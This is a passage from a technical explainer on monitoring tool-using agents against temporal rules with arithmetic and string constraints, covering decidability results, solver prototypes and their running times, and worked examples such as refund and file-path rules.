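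If the shop requires every instalment to be at least one cent, the sum has to rise each time. The conditions are then s ≤ 10,499, s ≤ 10,498, s ≤ 10,497 and so on, and the calculation never stops. A small change to a rule can therefore determine whether the monitor's calculation finishes. The monitor always reaches an answer for rules in the classes, but it may or may not reach one for a rule outside them.

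### Running times

Gianola and colleagues implemented their method in a prototype called MONTHE, which uses the solver cvc5 to check constraints and eliminate quantifiers. They tested 21 properties on five traces each. The table shows the two ticket rules and the three slowest properties, with times totaled over the five traces. "Size" is the length of the formula.

| Property | Size | Total | Preprocessing | Monitoring |
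|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest ticket | 48 | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Cheapest ticket, and ends with T123 | 53 | 2.88 | 1.46 | 0.52 |
| Web shop, structure | 85 | 6.82 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Web shop, dynamics | 143 | 121.04 | 104.06 | 1.83 |
| "Lasertec" process, dynamics | 101 | 158.08 | 144.69 | 1.26 |

The paper gives no unit for these numbers, but they are probably seconds. The smallest total is 0.02, and 0.02 milliseconds would be too short for a program that calls a solver on five traces. The preprocessing and monitoring times also don't add up to the total. For the slowest property, they sum to 145.95, which leaves 12.13 of the total unexplained.

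For the slowest property, preprocessing (building the automaton) took 92% of the total time, so the temporal part of the rule accounted for much more of the time than the arithmetic did. An operator who checks many sessions against the same rule would need to build the automaton only once. Formula size alone doesn't predict the time, since the longer web shop formula took less time than the one for "lasertec".

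Gianola and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They say only that the traces have different lengths, so the time per event is unknown. They also don't compare the method with another monitor. Some properties are synthetic patterns, and others come from earlier work on verifying business processes. The results show that the method can work on rules like the ticket example, but not how it would perform in long agent sessions.

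Winkler and colleagues, two of whom also worked on MONTHE, avoid the large automaton. After each event, their monitor rewrites the rule into what the rest of the session still has to satisfy. This is called progression. For the rule about rising values, if x is 7, the remaining rule is

x > 7 and always (next(x) > x) and eventually (x = 10)

where x now stands for the next value. A solver then checks whether any trace satisfies this. If x is 12, the remaining rule starts with x > 12 and can't be satisfied, so the verdict is "permanently violated". If the trace already obeys the rule, the monitor instead checks whether the negation of the remaining rule can be satisfied.

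They compared the two approaches on 36 pairs of an arithmetic rule and a trace, with a time limit of 180 seconds:

| Monitor | Pairs completed |
|---|---|
| Progression | 32 |
| Automaton and conditions, new version in C++ | 19 |
| Automaton and conditions, earlier prototype in Python | 10 |

Progression completed every pair that either of the others did. On pairs that both progression and the C++ version completed, progression took on average 28% as long. The results don't show whether progression would be faster than MONTHE on the ticket rule, because the automaton-based monitors tested use the forward method of Felli and colleagues, and the test rules contain only numbers and no lookups such as price(t).

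The type of number can greatly affect the running time. For the rule `monotone_inc`, the C++ version took 0.075 (apparently in seconds) over the reals but reached the time limit over the integers, where progression took 0.037. For `emission`, progression was faster over the integers, taking less than 0.1 compared with more than 27 over the reals.

Progression is guaranteed to end for order comparisons of numbers and for the class with remainders, but Winkler and colleagues leave open whether it always ends for bounded lookback. There, it is likely to have trouble reaching the verdict "permanently violated", because the solver's search for a trace may run forever if none exists. For example, this could happen if x is already 12 and the rule requires each value to be one more than the last and at some point equal 10. Winkler and colleagues' tests on rules without data showed a similar pattern,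 with a permanent final verdict in every case where the automaton succeeded and progression ran out of time.

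## When a set of arithmetic rules can be shown consistent

Suppose the shop has three rules for returned goods. The refund must equal the invoice total minus the discount, the refund must be at least half of the total, and the agent may grant discounts of up to 60%. With t for the total, d for the discount and a for the refund, the rules are

a = t − d

2 × a ≥ t

10 × d ≤ 6 × t

If the agent grants a discount of 60 euros on an invoice of 100, it obeys the third rule. But when the customer returns the goods, no refund is possible.

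| Discount on 100 euros | Refund under the first rule | Minimum under the second | Permitted refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | none |

### Finding the conflict

These rules pass a satisfiability check. A solver looking for values of t, d and a that satisfy all three may return t = 100, d = 20 and a = 80. Checking whole sessions also finds no problem, because a session with a small discount obeys every rule. This remains true if another rule requires the agent to refund every return eventually.

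To find the conflict, the author has to search for a total and a discount that leave no permitted refund:

for some t and d: 0 ≤ d and 10 × d ≤ 6 × t and (for all a: not (a = t − d and 2 × a ≥ t))

The first rule can hold only if a = t − d, so the solver can replace a with t − d. The last part then becomes 2 × (t − d) < t, which is the same as t < 2 × d. Values such as t = 100 and d = 60 satisfy both this inequality and the limit on discounts. The smallest whole-number solution is t = 5 and d = 3. A permitted refund exists exactly when the discount is at most half of the total, so the shop can repair the rules by lowering the limit on discounts to 50%.

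Whether the agent can avoid the conflict depends on who sets the discount. If the agent does, a system that looks ahead, such as Agent-C, can reject a discount of 60 when another rule requires a later refund. If a manager sets it, the agent cannot avoid the conflict. Researchers call a specification unrealizable if no strategy can guarantee it against everything the environment might do. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) studies unrealizability for shields, which are programs that correct another system's actions, with rules written in LTL modulo theories. *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (2025) studies the opposite task, constructing a strategy that always works.

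The author also has to know whether a session can reach the bad state at all, since other rules may prevent it. This is again a satisfiability problem, with the conflict as the goal:

always (10 × d ≤ 6 × t) and eventually (t < 2 × d)

A solver can easily check whether a set of arithmetic rules is consistent when each comparison concerns a single event. The problem can become undecidable when rules relate values at different events.

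### Decidable and undecidable theories

Without any temporal operators, the answer depends on the kind of number and on whether a formula can multiply two unknowns.

| Theory | Example | Answer | Does an algorithm exist for all such formulas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integers with addition and order | for some x and y: 6x + 10y = 45 | no, because the left side is even | yes |
| Real numbers with addition, products and order | for some x: x² + 3x + 5 = 0 | no, because 3² − 4 × 5 is negative | yes |
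| Integers with addition, products and order | for some x, y and z: x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 | yes | no |

Mojżesz Presburger proved the first result in 1929. His method removes quantifiers one at a time, as in the refund example. It also needs divisibility statements, since "for some y, x = y + y" becomes "2 divides x". With many quantifiers, the running time can grow doubly exponentially in the length of the formula.

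In 1948, Alfred Tarski published a method for removing "for some x" from statements about real numbers. It turns "x² + bx + c = 0 for some x" into the equivalent condition b² − 4c ≥ 0, and it works for any combination of polynomial equations and inequalities.

Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no general method can decide whether a set of rules is consistent when the rules can multiply integer variables. His proof completed earlier work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Together they showed that for every computer program there is a polynomial equation that has an integer solution exactly when the program stops. A search may find a solution, but there is no general way to tell when an equation has none. For example, Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found the first way to write 42 as a sum of three integer cubes only in 2019, and the three integers have 17 digits each.

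A rule about percentages contains such a product if both the percentage p and the total t are unknown. If p is a whole number from 0 to 100, the rule's author can avoid the problem by splitting the rule into 101 cases, one for each value of p. In each case p is a constant, so p × t is linear. Cedar avoids the problem by limiting all numbers to 64 bits.

### Two counters are enough for undecidability

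Even with a decidable theory, satisfiability of temporal rules can be undecidable. The proof uses the two-counter machine from the result about anticipatory monitoring.

Take an agent that moves items one at a time from shelf A to shelf B. Let x and y be the numbers of items on the two shelves, and let s be the current line of these instructions:

1. If x = 0, go to line 4. Otherwise, go to line 2.
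2. Take an item from shelf A and go to line 3.
3. Put an item on shelf B and go to line 1.
4. Stop.

The following rules describe a run that starts with one item on shelf A. As before, "next" is the weak version.

```
s = 1 and x = 1 and y = 0
always ((s = 1 and x = 0)  -> next(s) = 4 and next(x) = x     and next(y) = y)
always ((s = 1 and x != 0) -> next(s) = 2 and next(x) = x     and next(y) = y)
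always (s = 2              -> next(s) = 3 and next(x) = x - 1 and next(y) = y)
always (s = 3              -> next(s) = 1 and next(x) = x     and next(y) = y + 1)
eventually (s = 4)
```

The rules leave no choice about what happens next until s is 4:

| Event | s | x | y | What the rules require next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | x is not 0, so s becomes 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | x falls by 1 and s becomes 3 |
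| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | y rises by 1 and s becomes 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | x is 0, so s becomes 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | nothing |

This trace obeys all the rules, so they are satisfiable. Suppose a faulty version of line 2 goes to line 3 without taking an item. Then x stays at 1, y takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, and s never becomes 4, so no finite trace obeys the new rules.

An author can translate any two-counter program in this way. If the program stops after n steps, its run is a trace of n + 1 events that satisfies the rules. Conversely, any trace that satisfies the rules must follow the program step by step until s reaches the last line, so if such a trace exists, the program stops. An algorithm that could always decide satisfiability could therefore decide whether any given two-counter program stops.

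As in the proof about monitoring, this is impossible. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two counters are enough for any computation. A single counter can store two numbers a and b as 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ. To add 1 to a, the machine doubles the counter. The shelf program does this by putting two items on shelf B for each one it takes from shelf A.

The proof uses no quantifiers, and it also works over the rational numbers because every value in the run is a whole number. Geatti and colleagues reach the same conclusion for LTLf modulo theories by showing that the logic can express a kind of numeric planning problem that Malte Helmert proved undecidable in 2002.

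### Rules that only compare numbers

If rules can compare numbers at different events but not add to them, satisfiability becomes decidable. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Constraint LTL* (Demri and D'Souza, 2007) proves that satisfiability over infinite traces is PSPACE-complete for LTL with comparisons such as x < next(y) and x = next(x), over both the integers and the natural numbers. LTL without data has the same complexity. *Constraint Automata on Infinite Data Trees* (Demri and Quaas, 2023) reports that the result also holds for integers if rules may compare values with constants, as in x = 50.

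The method replaces the numbers with their order. Between one event and the next, a single variable x can only rise, fall or stay the same. With more variables there are more cases, but the number is still finite. An automaton can then read a sequence of these cases and check that the values shared by neighbouring cases are in the same order in both.

Over the rational numbers, every sequence that passes this check can be matched by actual values, because there is always another rational number between any two different ones. Over the integers, matching values may not exist. For example, a rule might require that y never changes, x falls at every event, and x stays above y. Every pair of neighbouring events is possible on its own, but only finitely many integers lie between y and the first value of x. An infinite trace can therefore obey this rule with rational numbers but not with integers.

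Demri and D'Souza solve this with an automaton that accepts every sequence that integers can produce, and possibly some others, but integers can produce any accepted sequence that ends in a repeating cycle. This is enough because an automaton that accepts at least one sequence also accepts one that ends in a repeating cycle.

In a finite session, the difficulty disappears if the rules contain no constants. For example, x can fall a thousand times and stay above y if it starts at y + 1,001. With constants, it still matters whether the numbers are integers or rationals. If x must rise at every event and stay strictly between 0 and 10, a session can have at most nine events over the integers, but any number over the rationals.

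The logic can express that a refund never exceeds the total, or that a discount never falls. Demri shows that satisfiability stays in PSPACE for LTL with conditions on remainders, such as "x and y leave the same remainder when divided by 7", which are useful for calendars. But satisfiability can become undecidable when comparisons allow even adding a constant. According to Demri and D'Souza, Comon and Cortier proved this for natural numbers and comparisons of the form x < next(y) + 2.

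The refund rule a = t − d doesn't fit because it contains a subtraction. An author could have a tool report the amount due as a separate value u and write a = u instead. But the solver would then have no constraint linking u to the discount. After the shop lowers the discount limit to 50%, the solver could still report a conflict with t = 100 and u = 40, which no permitted discount can produce.

### Storing a value for later comparison

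The comparisons above involve values that are at most a fixed number of events apart. A rule that no two refunds may have the same reference number has to compare values at any distance. The freeze quantifier makes this possible by storing the current value of a variable under another name. If x is the reference number of the current refund, the rule is

always (store x as y, and from the next event on, always x ≠ y)

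This rule uses only equality, but it makes the problem much harder. *On the freeze quantifier in Constraint LTL*, by Demri, Lazić and Nowak, proves that satisfiability over infinite traces becomes undecidable with one changing variable and two stored values, even if the numbers have no order. If only finitely many values are possible, for instance because the shop has a fixed list of reference numbers, the problem is decidable but may need exponential memory.

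Demri and colleagues show that a rule that tests only equality and does not use the freeze quantifier needs at most n × (j + 1) different values, where n is the number of variables in the rule and j is the maximum number of events it looks ahead. For example, a rule that neighbouring reference numbers must differ has one variable and looks one event ahead, so two values are enough, as in the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. By contrast, the rule with the freeze quantifier needs a new number at every event.

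This supply of new numbers makes it possible to count with equality alone. Suppose an agent opens each support ticket under a new number and later closes it by that number. The count of open tickets acts as a counter that rises by 1 when the agent opens a ticket and falls by 1 when it closes one, and a second kind of ticket gives a second counter.

The constant variables that store values in LTLf modulo theories can't always replace the freeze quantifier, because each holds only one value at a time. In the rule about reference numbers, the freeze quantifier is inside "always", so it stores another value at each event and keeps all the old ones.

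Demri and colleagues restore decidability by forbidding this combination. In their "flat fragment", a rule can't store a value inside "always" or before "until". Satisfiability is then PSPACE-complete for order comparisons over the integers and the real numbers. The fragment can express that some reference number occurs twice, but not that all of them are different. A monitor can check either rule by keeping a set of the numbers used so far.

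### Searching through longer and longer traces

Even when satisfiability is undecidable, a program can look for a trace that obeys the rules. Geatti and colleagues' 2022 procedure examines traces of one event, then two, then three, and so on. It treats the values at each event as separate unknowns, so next(d) at event 3 becomes d4. It also splits each temporal operator into a part about the current event and a part about the rest. For example, "eventually p" means that p holds now or that "eventually p" holds at the next event.

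For each length, the procedure makes two checks with an SMT solver:

- Can a trace begin with this many events, if the procedure leaves open what comes later? If not, no trace of any greater length obeys the rules either, and the procedure returns "unsatisfiable".
- Can a trace end here and obey all the rules? If so, it returns "satisfiable".

If neither check gives an answer, the procedure adds another event. In the following examples, d is a discount.

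| Rules | Result |
|---|---|
| d starts at 0 and rises by 20 at each event; eventually d = 60 | satisfiable, with a trace of 4 events |
| d starts at 25; d is always a multiple of 20 | unsatisfiable, after 1 event |
| d starts at 0 and rises by 20 at each event; eventually d = 50 | the procedure never stops |
| The same, but d is never above 100 | unsatisfiable, after 7 events |

In the third row, the discount goes from 40 to 60, so it can never be 50. But the procedure can't rule out any beginning, because it can always postpone "eventually d = 50" to a later event. In the last row, the seventh value would be 120, above the limit, so no trace can reach a seventh event. A realistic upper limit in the rules can therefore help the procedure finish.

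Researchers call this a semi-decision procedure because, even with a decidable theory, it is certain to stop only if some trace obeys the rules.

Geatti and colleagues added the procedure to BLACK, their satisfiability checker for temporal logic, and used Z3 as the solver. They tested 990 formulas, generated from five patterns by varying a number N. The table shows the largest N that BLACK solved within the five-minute time limit.

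| Pattern | Numbers | Largest N | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counter rises from 0 to N | integers | 2,590 | 4 min 50 s |
| N positive numbers, each above the last, have a sum that is too small for them | integers | 57 | 4 min 30 s |
| A value rises to 10ᴺ by factors of 10 and then falls back to 1 | rationals | 234 | 4 min 43 s |
| A sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … comes very close to 2 | rationals | 113 | 4 min 46 s |
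| A function defined by recursion is computed for N steps | integers | 387 | 4 min 28 s |

The first pattern needs a trace of N + 1 events, and BLACK found one with 2,591 events. An older encoding of the counter with only true-or-false variables took orders of magnitude longer on the harder cases. The second pattern is unsatisfiable, and BLACK proved this for N up to 57. All the patterns are artificial, and their results vary too much to predict how long BLACK would take on a shop's rules. Trace length is a poor guide to running time, since BLACK could handle simple counting over thousands of events but reached the time limit on sums of a few dozen unknowns.

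### Recognising a search that makes no progress

People can often see that a search will never succeed because it keeps returning to the same situation. *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) adds a rule that lets the search procedure detect this. At each event, the procedure computes what the past implies about the current values. The monitor for the ticket-buying agent made a similar calculation, but worked backwards from the goal.

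Take the earlier example of a discount that starts at 60 or more, never falls, and must eventually be 50. If d is the old value and d′ the new one, the past implies

for some d: d ≥ 60 and d′ ≥ d

which simplifies to d′ ≥ 60. Another event gives the same condition again, and the remaining obligations are also the same. The new rule therefore abandons the search, and the procedure returns "unsatisfiable".

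This never loses a solution. If a trace could reach the goal from the later event, cutting out the events since the earlier one would give a shorter trace that also reaches the goal. The shortest successful trace therefore never contains such a repetition.

The procedure can also stop when a new condition is stricter than an earlier one. For example, if the discount has to rise by at least 1 at each event, the past implies d ≥ 61, then d ≥ 62, then d ≥ 63. But if the discount starts at 0 and rises by exactly 20 at each event, the conditions are d = 20, d = 40, d = 60 and so on. None of these implies another, so the procedure still runs forever if the goal is a discount of 50.

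The procedure always stops if the past can imply only finitely many different conditions. Geatti and colleagues call this property finite memory and prove it for five classes of rules. In the table, "repeated conditions" are those inside "always" or before "until".

| Class | Restriction | A rule inside it | A rule outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons across events | no use of next(x) | always (a = t − d) | always (next(d) ≥ d) |
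| Only "eventually" and "next" | no "always" or "until" | eventually (next(d) = d + 5) | always (next(d) = d + 5) |
| Bounded lookback | comparisons form only short chains of values | always (10 × next(fee) = price) | always (next(sum) = sum + price) |
| Order comparisons over the rationals | repeated conditions contain no arithmetic | always (next(d) ≥ d) and eventually (d + fee = 50) | always (next(d) ≥ d + 5) |
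| Remainders over the integers | repeated conditions compare two variables only by equality or remainder | always (next(day) and day have the same remainder modulo 7) and eventually (day + delay = 100) | always (next(day) > day) |

The last two classes extend earlier results, which required every comparison in the rule to have the restricted form. They allow a rule to use addition in a condition that has to hold only once. But if an "eventually" is inside an "always", its condition counts as repeated, because the obligation may arise at every event.

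For one invoice, the refund rules from the beginning of this section have bounded lookback. The total stays the same, so all its copies count as one value, and every chain of comparisons between different events passes through it. If the shop adds a rule that the discount never falls, each discount is also compared with the next, so the chains can become as long as the session. The refund rule contains a subtraction, so the class of order comparisons doesn't apply either. The combined rules therefore lie outside all five classes, even though each rule belongs to one of them.

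The procedure still finishes in this case over the rationals, because at each event the past implies the same limits on the discount. An author doesn't have to know the class of a rule set in advance, since the new rule is correct for all of LTLf modulo theories. This is useful because no algorithm can always determine whether a rule set has bounded lookback, although an algorithm can test any particular limit on the length of the chains. In 2023, Geatti and colleagues had not added the new rule to BLACK and listed this as future work.

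### Finding a proof for every length

A discount that starts at 0 and rises in steps of 20 can never be 50. It starts as a multiple of 20, adding 20 gives another multiple of 20, and 50 isn't one. A property that holds at the start and remains true after every step is called an invariant. An invariant that rules out a value proves that no trace of any length can reach it.

Some solvers search for invariants automatically. Faella et al. translate rules in LTL modulo theories into automata and then into constrained Horn clauses, which are conditions of the form "if these facts hold, then this one holds". For the discount, the clauses describe an unknown set R:

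- R contains 0.
- If R contains d, it also contains d + 20.
- R doesn't contain 50.

If a solver finds such a set, here the multiples of 20, it has proved that the rules are unsatisfiable. It may fail to find one, because the problem remains undecidable. In experiments by Faella et al., this approach worked at least as well as an earlier specialised solver.

If no solver finds an invariant, a person can supply one. *LeanLTL* (2025) provides temporal logic over finite and infinite traces in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user writes the argument about multiples of 20, and Lean verifies each step. This approach also works for theories without a decision procedure, such as real arithmetic with exponents or trigonometric functions.

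Three recent papers cover related logics. *Verifying LTL for Infinite State Systems via Termination Analysis* (2026) applies methods for proving that programs stop. *STLSat* (2026) improves a satisfiability procedure for signal temporal logic, which describes quantities such as temperature over time. An earlier procedure, in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), requires every temporal operator to have a time limit.

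An "unsatisfiable" result alone doesn't show the author which rules to change. *LTLGuard* (2026), which uses small language models to translate requirements into LTL, passes the formulas to BLACK for a consistency check. The user gets a trace that obeys the formulas if they are consistent, and otherwise an unsatisfiable core, a smaller set of the original requirements that already contradict each other. For the refund rules with t = 100 and d = 60, the core would consist of the first two rules and exclude the limit on discounts, because 60 is within that limit. The author can resolve the conflict by changing either rule in the core, or by lowering the limit so that a discount of 60 can't occur.

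### Sessions with a limited number of calls

A program can also limit its search to traces up to a chosen length. If it finds one that obeys the rules, they are satisfiable, and checking the trace with a monitor can confirm this. If it finds none with up to 100 events, a trace of 101 events may still obey the rules, unless they permit no beginning of 100 events, which excludes all longer traces too.

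A limited search is enough for many agents because the operator stops each session after a fixed number of tool calls. If the limit is 100 calls, the solver checks at most 100 session lengths. It can decide each one when the rules use linear arithmetic, so satisfiability within that limit is decidable even for rules that describe a two-counter machine.

Whether the rules are consistent then depends on the limit on session length. If a discount starts at 0, rises by 20 at each event and must eventually reach 3,000, the shortest trace has 151 events. The rules are consistent for sessions of up to 200 calls but not for sessions of up to 100. An author who raises the limit has to repeat the search for conflicts, because a longer session may also reach a state in which no refund is permitted.

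## When a set of string and path rules can be shown consistent

Suppose one department requires every file the agent writes to lie inside "/home/ana/reports", and another requires every file to lie inside "/home/ana/taxes":

always, for all p: write_file(p) → inside(p, "/home/ana/reports")

always, for all p: write_file(p) → inside(p, "/home/ana/taxes")

An agent that writes nothing obeys both rules, so they pass a satisfiability check. If a third rule requires at least one write, no session can obey all three, because the third name in the path would have to be both "reports" and "taxes". Two directories have a path in common only if one contains the other.

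A solver finds this conflict only if it uses the correct test for "inside". In the table, the first directory is always "/home/ana/reports".

| Second directory | A write that obeys both rules | The same with a text-prefix test |
|---|---|---|
| /home/ana/reports/2026 | /home/ana/reports/2026/june.txt | /home/ana/reports/2026/june.txt |
| /home/ana/taxes | none | none |
| /home/ana/reports-old | none | /home/ana/reports-old/june.txt |

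In the last row, a solver with the text-prefix test would call the rules consistent, although the agent can never write a file.

All of these conflicts arise within a single event. Now let w be the agent's working directory. The agent starts in "reports", may only move to directories inside the current one, and must at some point be in "taxes":

w = (home, ana, reports) and always (w is a prefix of next(w)) and eventually (w = (home, ana, taxes))

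No session obeys this rule, but as with the discount that could never be 50, trying longer and longer sessions doesn't reveal this.

### How much two paths share

A program can check any set of rules of this kind for consistency. Demri and Deters (2016) prove in *Temporal Logics on Strings with Prefix Relation* that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for LTL with the prefix relation on strings, as it is for LTL without data. They couldn't simply reuse the method for numbers, because any two numbers can be ordered by size, but two strings may have no prefix relation. For example, neither "reports" nor "taxes" is a prefix of the other.

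Their solution is to replace the strings by numbers. For any two strings, they take the length of the longest common prefix, which they write as clen. The letters can be whole directory names, since the proof also covers an unlimited supply of letters. Take three paths:

- r = (home, ana, reports)
- j = (home, ana, reports, june.txt)
- t = (home, ana, taxes)

| clen | r | j | t |
|---|---|---|---|
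| r | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| j | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| t | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The longest common prefix of a path with itself is the whole path, so the diagonal entries are the path lengths. A path x is a prefix of y exactly when clen(x, y) = clen(x, x). For example, r is a prefix of j because clen(r, j) and clen(r, r) are both 3, but t is not a prefix of j because t has three names and shares only the first two with j.

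Not every table of numbers comes from actual strings. Demri's talk *Temporal Logics on Strings with Prefix Relation* (2015) gives three conditions that the numbers must meet:

1. Two strings never share more than the length of either one.
2. If x shares less with y than y shares with z, then x shares exactly as much with z as with y. In the table, t shares two names with j and j shares three with r, so t must share two with r.
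3. If there are only k letters, then among enough strings that branch off at the same point, two must continue with the same letter. With an unlimited supply of names, this condition disappears.

The second condition explains the conflict between the two departments. A path p inside both directories would have clen(t, p) = 3 and clen(r, p) = 3. But clen(r, t) is 2, which is less than clen(t, p), so the condition requires clen(r, p) to be 2.

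For a temporal rule, the program uses one number for each pair of strings among the constants, the current values and the next values. It requires the numbers for the next values at one event to equal those for the current values at the following event. The rule then compares only whole numbers, so Demri and D'Souza's method for such rules can decide it. In the example, clen(r, w) is 3 at the first event, and the conditions keep it at 3. The agent therefore never reaches "taxes", which would require a value of 2.

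The same method works for rules that compare lengths, such as "each new path is at least as deep as the last", and for rules with past operators such as "once" and "since". The proof is about infinite traces, but a rule author can apply it to finite agent sessions by adding a variable that marks the end of the session and ignoring everything after it.

Consistency is easier to check if the rules compare strings only within one event. According to Demri, satisfiability is NP-complete for prefix constraints combined with "and", "or" and "not".

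### Directories as a tree

Kartzow and Weidner's *Model Checking Constraint LTL over Trees* (2015) independently obtained the same complexity result without replacing paths by numbers. It considers a tree in which every node has infinitely many children. This matches a file system in which a directory may contain any number of subdirectories with arbitrary names. Each value is a node of the tree, and x is a prefix of y if the route from the root to y passes through x.

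The method tracks the shape that the current values form together with their common ancestors. Finitely many variables can form only finitely many shapes, so a long enough trace must repeat a shape. The program then searches for a loop that ends in the same shape as it began without bringing the values closer together, because the agent can repeat such a loop forever.

The distance condition handles the same problem that arises with integers that must keep falling but stay above a limit. If the agent must move to a higher directory at every event and always stay below the root, the shape may stay the same for a while, but the distance to the root keeps shrinking, so no infinite trace obeys the rule.

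Kartzow and Weidner also show how to decide whether a given model has a run that obeys the rule. For an agent, the model could describe which directories its tools can switch between. Kartzow and Weidner's logic includes alphabetical order, which Demri and Deters's method can't handle. A rule can therefore require each new report to come after the last one alphabetically, as "2026-07" comes after "2026-06". But the logic can't compare lengths. They call combining the two logics a very challenging open task.

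### Rules about the end of a path

File extensions require comparing suffixes. A rule might require each new path to start with the confirmed directory and end with the previous file's extension. Demri listed the combination of prefix and suffix comparisons as an open problem in 2015.

*Undecidability of Reachability for Constraint Automata on Words* (Michaliszyn, preprint, October 2026) proves that satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete for LTL with prefix, suffix, equality and any number of constant words. The proof is for words made of the letters 0 and 1, but the construction doesn't seem to depend on having only two letters.

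The proof represents each word by two words of equal length. The first records how the word begins, and the second records how it ends, in reverse. For example, 0010 becomes the pair (0010, 0100). This turns "ends with" into "begins with" for the second words, so the method of Demri and Deters applies.

A solver may return pairs that don't come from any single word. In (0, 1), for instance, the first part requires a word that begins with 0 and the second requires one that ends with 1, but no one-letter word does both. Michaliszyn therefore gives a procedure that turns all the pairs into actual words, usually longer ones, so that there is enough room to meet the requirements at both ends. If the rule has no constants, (0, 1) becomes 001.

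The two parts must have equal length. Otherwise a solver could assign (0, 00) to u and (00, 0) to v. Then u would be a proper prefix of v and v a proper suffix of u, which is impossible because each word would have to be longer than the other.

Rules may also require one word to occur inside another. For example, "june" occurs inside "report-june-final" because the helper word "report-june" ends with "june" and is a prefix of "report-june-final". The solver only has to find one such helper. The method cannot show that a word does not occur inside another, because the solver would have to rule out every possible helper.

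### A counter made of words

Other methods would fail too, because Michaliszyn proves that no algorithm works once rules can also require that neither of two words occurs inside the other. His proof uses constraint automata, which are finite machines with registers that each hold a word. At every step, the machine compares old and new words and moves to another state. Reachability, or whether the machine can ever enter a given state, is undecidable with eight registers, even if no rule mentions a particular word.

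As in the proof for arithmetic, the machine has to imitate two counters. It can't join words or measure their length, so Michaliszyn represents each counter by a pair of words:

| Value | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 01 | 00 |
| 2 | 0100 | 0101 |
| 3 | 01000101 | 01000100 |

Each new first word joins the two old words, and each new second word repeats the old first word. The machine checks only the following comparisons:

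- The new first word begins with the old first word and ends with the old second word.
- The new second word ends with the old first word.
- Neither the old second word nor the new second word occurs inside the other.
- Within each pair, neither word occurs inside the other.

For the step from 1 to 2, 0100 begins with 01 and ends with 00, while 0101 ends with 01 and does not contain 00.

These conditions also allow other choices, such as following (01, 00) with (0100, 101). The value of a counter is therefore the number of steps from the starting pair, whatever words appear along the way. This definition makes sense only if all routes from the starting pair to the same final pair have the same number of steps.

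Suppose one route were shorter than another. Michaliszyn compares pairs on the two routes that are equally far from the end. Using the ban on one word occurring inside another, he shows that the second word on the shorter route never occurs inside the first word on the longer one. But both routes start from the same pair, and the longer one starts some steps earlier. Its first step puts the starting pair's second word at the end of the next first word, and every later first word begins with the one before it. So when the shorter route starts, its second word already occurs inside the first word on the longer route. This is a contradiction, so the routes are equally long.

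| Counter operation | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Set to 0 | copies the starting pair |
| Test for 0 | compares the counter with the starting pair |
| Add 1 | takes one step to a new pair |
| Subtract 1 | moves a spare pair forward from the start until it is one step before the counter, then copies it |

Subtraction needs the search because a direct step back could lead to a pair that is not a counter value. For example, the pair (01, 100) can also step to (0100, 0101), but the machine can't reach (01, 100) from (0, 1). The machine needs one pair for the start, two for the counters and one for the search, which makes eight words.

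An LTL rule can describe the same machine, using variables for the words and the current state. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable for LTL with these comparisons, and also for LTL with prefix, suffix and "occurs inside", if "occurs inside" can be negated freely.

The result corrects a 2023 claim by Michaliszyn, Jan Otop and Piotr Wieczorek that memory polynomial in the input's length is enough even with this last comparison. A preprint from March 2026 identified an error in their argument and restricted the claim to rules that use "occurs inside" only positively. If the new proof is right, nobody can repair the original claim.

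The new paper is a preprint. Michaliszyn reports that language models, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, contributed substantively to both proofs, including the definition of a counter step. He simplified the arguments and takes responsibility for them. The counter proof is only a few pages long, so other specialists should be able to check it easily.

In the sequence above, the words double in length at each step, so a counter value of 20 requires words of 1,048,576 letters. Real paths are much shorter, since Linux accepts at most 4,096 bytes per path in a system call. A fixed limit like this makes the number of possible paths finite, so satisfiability is decidable in principle, just as Cedar's 64-bit limit makes multiplication decidable. But the limit has to be a known number. Michaliszyn shows that the problem for infinite runs stays undecidable if the rule requires only that some limit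 exists.

### Building new strings

Counting is much easier if a rule can build strings. Let x start as the empty string and require

next(x) = x + "a"

where + joins two strings. The values are "", "a", "aa" and so on, and their lengths are 0, 1, 2 and so on. To subtract 1, a rule can require x = next(x) + "a", and to test for zero it can compare x with the empty string. Two such variables are enough to describe a two-counter machine. Demri makes the same connection in general. Strings with a single letter behave like whole numbers, and LTL over whole numbers is undecidable if rules can add 1.

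The prefix relation is weaker than joining because it only requires next(x) to be at least as long as x, while joining specifies exactly how much longer it must be. "The discount never falls" and "the discount rises by 20" differ in the same way.

The following table applies the results to rules an operator might write. The last column concerns all rules that use the same comparisons, in any combination.

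| Rule | Comparison across events | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Each working directory lies inside the one before | prefix | PSPACE-complete |
| Each new path is at least as deep as the last | length | PSPACE-complete |
| Each report's name comes after the last alphabetically | alphabetical order | PSPACE-complete |
| Each copy's path ends with the name of the file before it | suffix | PSPACE-complete, according to the preprint |
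| Each new file name contains the previous one | "occurs inside", used positively | PSPACE-complete, according to the preprint |
| Of two consecutive file names, neither contains the other | "neither occurs inside the other", with prefix and suffix | undecidable, according to the preprint |
| Each backup's name is the previous name plus ".bak" | joining | undecidable |

A single rule from an undecidable class may still be easy to check for consistency. The backup rule on its own has solutions, such as "june.txt", "june.txt.bak" and "june.txt.bak.bak".

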